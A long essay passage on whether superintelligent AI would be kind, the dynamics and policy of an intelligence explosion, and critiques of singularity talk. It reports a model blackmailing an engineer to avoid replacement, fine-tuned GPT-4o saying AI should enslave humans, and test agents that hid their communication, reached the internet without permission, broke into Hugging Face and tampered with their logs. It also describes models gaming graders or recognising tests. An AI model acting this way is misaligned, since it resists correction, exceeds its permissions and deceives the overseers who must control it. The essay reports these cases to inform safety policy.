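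One argument is that humans evolved in groups, where caring for children and allies helped them survive. This explains why intelligence and empathy occur together in us, but gives no reason to expect both in something with a different history. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) wrote that even an intelligent alien from a social species might show loyalty to its group or resent free-riders, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things "even to the slightest degree".

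How a machine is made could still affect whether it has empathy. A whole brain emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copied, as Bostrom noted, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Language models are an intermediate case because they never had parents or allies but learned from the writing of people who did. That writing contains a great deal of both kindness and cruelty.

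### Would a good enough reasoner discover what is right?

Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers reasoned that if intelligence brings rationality, and rationality brings morality, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. David Hume, by contrast, thought that reason helps us get what we want but doesn't determine what we want. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He also pointed out that Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that includes morality, and that a machine could be extremely intelligent without it.

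Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument against the Kantian expectation. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom's examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

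Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. To show how this differs from full rationality, he uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called such a preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, even when his plan is to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

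The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. If some moral beliefs do motivate anyone who holds them, a machine might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Oxford University Press (2015) published a similar point about Kant. Even if all rational agents with conscious goals and values would eventually agree, a machine might have no conscious goals or values and still be superbly efficient at manipulating the world.

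The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, spelled out what would have to be true for reason alone to make a machine moral:

- there are objective moral facts;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are;
- any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Those numbers are only an illustration, but someone who finds each condition fairly plausible should be less confident that all three are true.

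Even if all three were true, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls a case from a later book by Bostrom. Suppose that the correct morality requires us to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains turn matter into pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might take us apart and use our atoms to make something that does it better. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies would be used to produce pleasure. Few people would call a machine kind if it had to be persuaded to accept this compromise, even though it would be moral on this theory.

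### Could a machine think its way out of a bad goal?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), by the philosophers Müller and Cannon, accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for the narrow kind of intelligence he defined. It objects to combining the thesis with talk of superintelligence, which means exceeding people in virtually every field. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a general superintelligence should be able to do so too.

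Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Those who warn about AI suppose that such a program could work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Neither thought is about the stones on the board, so the program must be able to consider the wider world. They ask why it should be able to think of murder but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

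Häggström replies that the machine could think both, but would judge them by the goal it already has. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considering whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for what is better is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. Bostrom had already argued more generally that an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later.

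There are exceptions in which a machine would change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker becomes a conservationist, and promises 10^17 paperclips in return for agreeing. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal for that reason and not because of any moral insight.

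Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but they don't show that reflection would lead to kindness. They even think a superintelligent being might find some good arguments for human extinction. When people change their aims after reflection, they usually draw on something else they care about. A man who gives up gambling for his children's sake already loved them. A machine with no concern for people might have no such motive to become kind.

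Häggström's reply also has a weakness, which he acknowledges. It assumes that the machine has one stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend. Machine learning systems may not have such a goal. Their developers reward many kinds of behaviour, which may produce conflicting tendencies like those in people. Reflection could change such a mind considerably, for better or worse.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than some of its supporters suggest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that it shows only that a clever and callous machine is possible, though people often use it as if it showed that such a machine is likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but denies that realistic training and competition would produce one. Both criticisms seem fair. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence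 guarantees kindness, but evidence is needed to determine how often the two occur together in the machines people build.

### Are cleverer people kinder?

*Solace* cites the intelligence researcher Linda Silverman, who described a strong moral sensitivity in extremely intelligent people, many of whom defend classmates from teasing or worry about world hunger. But plenty of people of ordinary intelligence do these things too, so such descriptions don't show that intelligence causes this sensitivity.

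Research on psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, gives a better test. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 115 would on average score 7% of a standard deviation lower on psychopathy than someone with an IQ of 100, a difference nobody would notice in daily life.

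Among the components of psychopathy, coldness and lack of remorse were associated with slightly lower intelligence, but charm and manipulativeness were associated with slightly higher intelligence. The first result gives a little support to the claim that intelligence brings empathy, while the second fits the worry that it makes people better at using others.

More basically, even a strong correlation between intelligence and empathy among people wouldn't tell us much about a machine without the biological equipment for affective empathy. Nearly all people have that equipment and, as Yudkowsky said when discussing IQ, they are all minor variations on one design.

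### What language models understand about feelings

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) tested the cognitive empathy of language models directly in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. They gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times, and the researchers compared the results with people's average scores from earlier trials of the tests.

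| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody should do in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| What somebody probably feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions somebody feels in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Which thoughts would help with your own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to another person's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |
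| Average | 81% | 56% |

The comparison is imperfect. Most of the people were students or online workers, and the right answers came from experts or psychological theories, which gives an advantage to a model trained on many psychology textbooks. Some of the questions are available online, so they might have been in the models' training data. However, the questions about managing your own emotions are protected by copyright, and the models' lead there was 30 percentage points, more than on any of the three tests whose questions are freely available.

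Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both the old and the new ones. Overall the two sets were equally difficult, although some of the new tests were easier than the originals and others harder. Other participants judged that 88% of the new situations didn't closely resemble any of the old ones. A model that had only memorised the published answers could hardly have written these tests. The researchers tested the six models in December 2024 and January 2025, and current models are much more capable in general.

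People also tend to find AI's replies compassionate. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum, without knowing who had written each answer. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter replies, which probably accounts for some of the difference. In four experiments reported in 2025 by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, a total of 556 people rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human responders, including trained crisis-line workers. This held even when the participants knew which replies came from AI.

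These results are good evidence of cognitive empathy. Schlegel and colleagues say their results don't show whether AI can simulate affective empathy. The ratings measure how a reply comes across to a reader, so a skilled flatterer would also do well on them.

Models can also use this understanding against people. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* describes a test in which a model learned from an email that an engineer was having an affair, and tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. To choose that threat, the model needed some grasp of what the engineer would fear.

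### Good and bad values come in clusters

An experiment from February 2025 shows how easily a model's treatment of people can change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI's attitude to humans. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

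After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code, about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful or hostile. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, for example. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers also trained a version on the same code, but with examples in which users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That version showed almost none of the bad behaviour. So the bad behaviour came from training on examples in which the assistant did something harmful behind the user's back, not from the code itself.

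The likely explanation is that a model learns from human writing which traits tend to go together. People who secretly sabotage their customers' software are usually untrustworthy in other ways, so training on one kind of betrayal strengthens the others. This gives the argument from origins some support, because it suggests that language models pick up values in clusters rather than one at a time at random. Training a model to be honest with users might similarly make it more considerate in general. But some clusters are bad, and a fairly small amount of training moved a capable model towards one of them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone keeps a machine kind.

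### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton doesn't expect machines to develop empathy on their own. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that AI companies build "maternal instincts" into their models (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He also argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

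Hinton expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying. He wants the machines to care about people even once they are much smarter than us.

The proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence, then caring about people can be too, provided that somebody builds it in. Häggström's argument about the paperclip maker would even become reassuring, because a machine that really cared about people would see that losing this concern would be bad for them, and so would have a reason to keep it.

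The comparison with mothers doesn't explain how to build such a machine. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, because children whose mothers looked after them were more likely to survive. Developers have to rely on training, and Chalmers noted that this gives them only indirect control over a system's values, since they can reward its behaviour but can't write the values in directly. A model that has learned to care about people and one that has learned how caring people talk could give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. To tell them apart, developers would need to test the models in situations where helping people conflicts with a goal the model is pursuing and where it has no sign that it is being watched.

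## What would follow if it happened?

Most of the expected consequences of an intelligence explosion, good and bad, come from its speed. Cures and inventions that would otherwise take decades could arrive within years, but governments, companies and safety researchers would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes.

In September 2026, 22 researchers described these consequences in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. Pachocki and Clark help to run companies that are automating AI research, so the warning comes partly from insiders, though people in their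 position may overrate what they are building.

### How fast it could go

The 22 researchers expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate all of it in that time. Extending recent trends, they tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months.

They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level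 AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves open Trammell's question of how many researchers can usefully work at once.

To estimate the speed, they use published figures for r, the returns to research, in three areas of AI. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

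This is better read as a scenario than as a forecast. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also sets the crowding term, λ, at 1.4, although Jones's equation caps it at 1. A value of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The 22 researchers add that the figures for r come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, which probably makes those figures too high for a loop running on a fixed supply.

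### A century in a decade

Once machines can replace human researchers, companies can set them to work in fields outside AI, such as medicine, materials or energy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They hope for much longer healthy lives, and enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy.

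They illustrate the speed by compressing the past century in the same way. At ten times the actual pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to eight months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have needed to sleep. Technology would speed up far more than people's ability to argue, vote and make decisions.

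The main objection is that much of science isn't thinking. The 22 researchers concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test and approve. An AI that designed it in an afternoon would cut the wait from ten years to seven. But if the AI designed ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals could find enough volunteers to test them at the same time, patients would get ten times as many new treatments each year after those seven years. So AI could greatly increase the number of inventions without making the first ones arrive much sooner.

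Factories and institutions would be slow for similar reasons. Somebody has to build a plant before it can make a new material, and a court or parliament can't hear evidence ten times as fast just because a computer has produced ten times as much.

These delays could also be dangerous. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person individually. The mismatch may be smaller in computer security, where software can do much of both the attacking and the defending.

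### Growth, wages and labour's share

In industrialised countries, output per person has long grown at a fairly steady rate, and the share of total income that goes to workers, called labour's share, has also been fairly steady. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of how AI could change the growth rate or labour's share. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic, is also one of the 22 researchers.

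In one group of models, AI helps produce goods. A factory owner who doubles their machines today without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because there aren't enough people to run them. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, twice as many machines would make twice as many goods, including more machines. This typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. In other models, AI also produces ideas, so the machines improve as well as multiply, and growth speeds up further. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI is likely to bring faster growth and a lower labour share.

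A fall in labour's share of output doesn't have to mean lower wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and labour's share falls to 10%, the workers receive 100, two-thirds more than before. If the share falls to 3% instead, they receive 30, half as much as before.

Which of these happens depends largely on whether there is still necessary work that machines can't do. As long as there is, faster growth makes that work more valuable. Once a machine can do a whole job as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and that cost will probably keep falling. Most people's income would then depend on what they own, or on what their government taxes and redistributes.

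The usual objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that the work machines can't do would come to dominate the economy. When a product becomes very cheap, people spend more of their money on other things. If AI made software and furniture almost free but nursing still required human nurses, nursing would make up a growing share of the economy, which would hold back growth and support wages. The simulations by Davidson and colleagues suggest that this obstacle is temporary if AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

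### How people could lose control

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives several reasons why AI that improves itself might be extremely dangerous. The first is that self-improvement would probably speed up whatever creates risks more than whatever reduces them, so AI would become more capable while safety research, discussion inside the company and public understanding lagged behind.

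AI can do safety research too. The 22 researchers cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts had. But safety is usually harder to check than capability, which can be measured by how many problems a new model solves. A model that behaves well in every safety test may have done so because it recognised the tests.

Ord's second reason is that one AI system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. If it helped choose the next model's training data, it could pass on its goals, and that model could do the same. People would have to notice this in an enormous amount of research. Even at the low end of the estimate above, with 2 million AI researchers and 2,000 human ones, each person would have to supervise a thousand AI researchers. Lermen counts the volume of work that people would have to oversee among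 the differences between automated and human research.

A company could use other AI systems as supervisors. The 22 researchers say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. But sabotage across several generations would require a model to keep the same goal and hide it from everyone, and machine learning doesn't necessarily produce such stable goals. A model could also pass on its faults by accident.

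Ord's third reason is that when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a moderately dangerous one can do moderate harm and people can learn from it. The attack on Hugging Face was one such lesson. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents caused no known real-world harm.

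If the next model were several generations ahead, the first serious incident might involve a system that its developers couldn't stop. It might keep running on computers outside the company, in a network that was hard to shut down. The 22 researchers write that if people lost control of AI, humanity could in the worst case be pushed to the margins or die out. This could happen even if the system were simply indifferent to people. However, large jumps aren't inevitable, because developers can keep improving one model through extra training instead of waiting for the next, and they could test it after every small step.

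### How likely do researchers think it is?

Some AI safety experts give alarming estimates. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Hinton has repeatedly put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, according to NewsTomato's Korean news report *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026).

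These estimates cover different periods and different events, since people could survive a takeover. They are also personal judgements. A doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of complications may be relying on thousands of earlier operations, but there are no earlier intelligence explosions to count. The figures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't establish whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 30%.

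In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

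This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not about an intelligence explosion, which would remove the limits on capability that METR relied on. Safeguards and alignment training would have to improve at least as quickly as capabilities, and METR's review gives little reason to assume they would.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. Suppose one company or country is three months ahead of another at today's pace. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the rival's reaches the same speed three months later, the leader will by then have made about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

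According to the 22 researchers, a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in attacks on computer networks. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might threaten or attack before that happened.

The danger also exists within countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate problem from a takeover by the machines. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI did most of their work, far fewer people would have to cooperate. Solving the control problem could make such a takeover easier, because a perfectly obedient AI would help its owner seize power if told to.

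Outsiders who judged AI by the products on sale could miss the start of an intelligence explosion, because companies have reasons to keep their most capable models to themselves. A model that is good at AI research gives its owner an advantage, which selling access would share with rivals. Serving customers also uses chips that the company could use for experiments. And a company may consider a model too dangerous to release. Developers already use some models internally before anyone outside can, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May was an internal one.

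The main objection is that technology spreads. Rivals hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and steal secrets, and companies need income from customers to pay for their chips. The 22 researchers agree that this spread could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay is short now, but if the leaders moved ten times faster, it would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace, unless the followers sped up too.

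### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil hopes that people can keep up with AI by merging with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to remote computers, which would eventually expand human intelligence a millionfold.

The hardest problem with this plan is timing. The best methods for recording a living brain's activity are still extremely far from capturing all of it. A useful connection might need only a small fraction, but anything placed in the brain would still need years of safety trials. AI could speed up some of this work, and the 22 researchers mention the more speculative possibility that it might help develop interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. But if the technology can't be made without an intelligence explosion, it won't be ready in time to help people keep up with the explosion.

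It is also unclear how much of the person would remain. If somebody's intelligence grew a millionfold, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. This wouldn't trouble Kurzweil, who already regards AI as part of who people are. Someone who thinks of the brain as the person might see the result as a person attached to a far more intelligent machine.

Some machines might also matter morally in their own right. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people will have to decide what rights digital beings should have, a question they find difficult. A company could copy such a being a million times in a day. If every copy had a vote, the copies could outnumber human voters, but leaving them without any protection might wrong a million beings.

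### Reporting, inspectors and the means to pause

The 22 researchers want governments to prepare before they know whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it started. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they write. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue against waiting for a friendly superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, because some will arise before it exists.

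Their first proposal is that AI companies should report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. These would include:

- how much of its research a company has automated and how fast its AI is improving;
- how it divides research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers;
- how it supervises the AI systems it uses internally, and what has gone wrong with them.

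The spending figures would help economists estimate r, for which they have so far had to rely on old data and guesses. According to the 22 researchers, current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report.

They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An on-site inspector could see a model at work before its release, even if the company never released it. The requirements would be strictest for companies whose AI was best at AI research.

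To slow an explosion down, governments could limit how much capability may rise in a given period, or require adequate safety measures before a company goes further. The 22 researchers want regulators, companies and data centre operators to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads without shutting down the rest of a data centre. They also want research into how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement. They don't call for an immediate halt.

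A single company can pause, and Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack. But a pause is much harder to sustain when competitors continue. The 22 researchers acknowledge that the power to impose a pause is also dangerous, because a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite. A delay also harms anyone who would have benefited from an earlier cure.

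### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has become the most prominent opponent of such warnings. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, quotes a September television interview in which Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Huang made most of his case in the weeks before the 22 researchers published their paper, but it applies to the paper too.

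He objects that the probabilities have no scientific basis. According to NewsTomato, he said of Hinton's estimate that a number doesn't become science just because a scientist says it. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own estimate of 0%.

Huang also cites failed predictions. *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, recounts that Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that a decade later there were more jobs for radiologists than ever. This is a good reason to doubt Hinton's forecasts about jobs. Another of Huang's examples is weaker. He mocked a prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, but Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. The prediction was too early for most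 companies, but its basic claim was not absurd.

Jensen Huang's most relevant argument is about self-improvement. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026) reports that he described it as a set of sensible engineering methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data. A company can use them internally, he said, but it has to evaluate and test the product before releasing it. This doesn't address the 22 researchers' worry about what happens before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. On the day the paper came out, Nvidia launched a platform for controlling AI agents from testing onwards. One of its vice presidents said the platform could have stopped that attack if AI companies had been using it in their evaluations.

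Hong points out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, but adds that defending against rogue agents would also take chips. Huang's practical views are closer to those of the 22 researchers than his language suggests. He calls safety "paramount", and in August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He has also suggested that several independent bodies should assess the leading AI companies, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

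The main disagreement is about whether governments should act before serious harm occurs. Huang wants them to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, and he compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But engineers and regulators had decades to learn from car crashes, and no single crash could threaten everyone. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for AI if its first serious accidents are also small enough to recover from and there is time to change the rules before the next ones.

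## Why do some researchers call talk of a singularity superfluous?

Some critics say that talk of a singularity is useless because it doesn't help anybody predict what AI will do or decide how to respond. This differs from the technical objections of Walsh, Chollet and Thorstad, who argued that runaway progress was unlikely. Somebody can call the talk superfluous and still expect machines to become far more capable than people. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page that tries to debunk popular beliefs about AI, admits that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, but adds that nobody can rule out an invasion by an alien superintelligence either, and governments don't plan for that.

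Some critics consider a singularity too remote to discuss. That argument depended on slow progress in AI and no longer holds in 2026. Others call the idea too vague, compare it to a faith or a sales pitch, say it rests on a misunderstanding of how technology changes society, or think it distracts from a better question. Fast progress has weakened parts of these other arguments without refuting them, and has strengthened the complaint about vagueness.

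### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars one day, and the settlements may become crowded. But anyone working on that problem now would have to guess what the settlements would be like, and would have less time for problems that already exist.

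Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the comparison ignored AI companies' goals. Several companies were spending heavily to build machines that could match people at everything, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

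Ng's comparison was reasonable for the AI of 2015, when a system that recognised faces couldn't do anything else, but it doesn't fit the AI of 2026. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Researchers also no longer have to guess what a badly behaved AI agent would do, because they can study the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

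Andreas Dengel, a director at the German research centre DFKI, makes a more careful version of the argument. He considers the singularity possible in the long term but not imminent. He argues in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* that people still design each generation of AI, with some help from the previous one, and that the machines lack causal thinking and the ability to keep learning. He may be right about that, but "long-term" no longer means centuries. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is only 14 years away, and governments plan pensions and power stations further ahead.

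Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments now concern speed and scale. He says these arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the resulting changes more gradual than believers expect, not that AI is heading towards a different outcome.

### What would anyone measure?

Altman and Hassabis mean different things by "singularity". Even if every AI company published all its figures, including benchmark scores, the speed of its research and the share of the work that AI does, Altman could still say that the singularity had begun and Hassabis that it was years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, which he thought showed more about how hard the singularity might be to recognise than about whether it had arrived.

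The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the difficulty goes deeper than sloppy language. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, compare AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The engineers knew at once that the bomb worked, because it exploded. AGI has no such test, and Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in each of the usual ways to define it:

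- **By its effects on the world.** Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory can settle the question by testing the AI alone.
- **By how it works inside.** Researchers can't easily observe whether a system really understands or plans.
- **By its scores on tests.** Developers can build systems that beat the tests without being much use in practice.

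A singularity would be harder still to detect, because part of its definition concerns the future. To find out whether events had become unforeseeable, researchers would have to make forecasts and wait to see whether they failed. They could therefore identify a singularity only some years after it had started.

The writer Mike Brock doubts that even "more intelligent" has a clear meaning. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) notes that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring had defined it, for the purposes of testing, as whatever intelligence tests test. Brock argues that people who speak of amounts of intelligence have never justified treating it as a quantity. If he is right, nobody can say what would increase in an intelligence explosion.

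The best reply is to replace the vague words with specific ones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares "AGI" to a cloud. From a distance, people can point at a cloud without caring exactly where its edges are. But AI is now inside the cloud, because it meets some definitions of AGI and falls well short of others. There would have been no confusion if AI had met every definition at about the same time, but its abilities have developed very unevenly. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, people seriously claimed that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

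Toner therefore suggests naming the event that is supposed to change everything, such as the full automation of AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Researchers could check for any of these, or for self-sustaining acceleration, without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Acceleration would be difficult to measure in practice because companies keep adding researchers and chips, but it is measurable in principle, whereas no amount of data could settle whether "the singularity" is here.

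Critics are right that the word "singularity" is vague, but this objection doesn't apply to most of what people use the word to discuss. The objection also doesn't depend on slow progress in AI. The differences between definitions hardly mattered when AI was far from meeting any of them, but they matter more now that it is closer.

### A faith or a sales pitch?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi treated belief in a singularity as a creed. In his 2016 essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, he described "singularitarians" as people who believe that artificial ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. He equally dismissed "AItheists", who are certain that machines can never be intelligent.

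Floridi thought true AI was utterly implausible but not logically impossible. He objected that singularitarians rely on the word "could" without separating what is plausible from what is only logically possible. A man who feels unwell today could be ill tomorrow, which is a reason to cancel a meeting. He could also be a butterfly dreaming that it is a man, but that bare possibility is no reason to change his plans. Floridi considered the singularity a worry for people in rich countries who had forgotten the real evils in the world.

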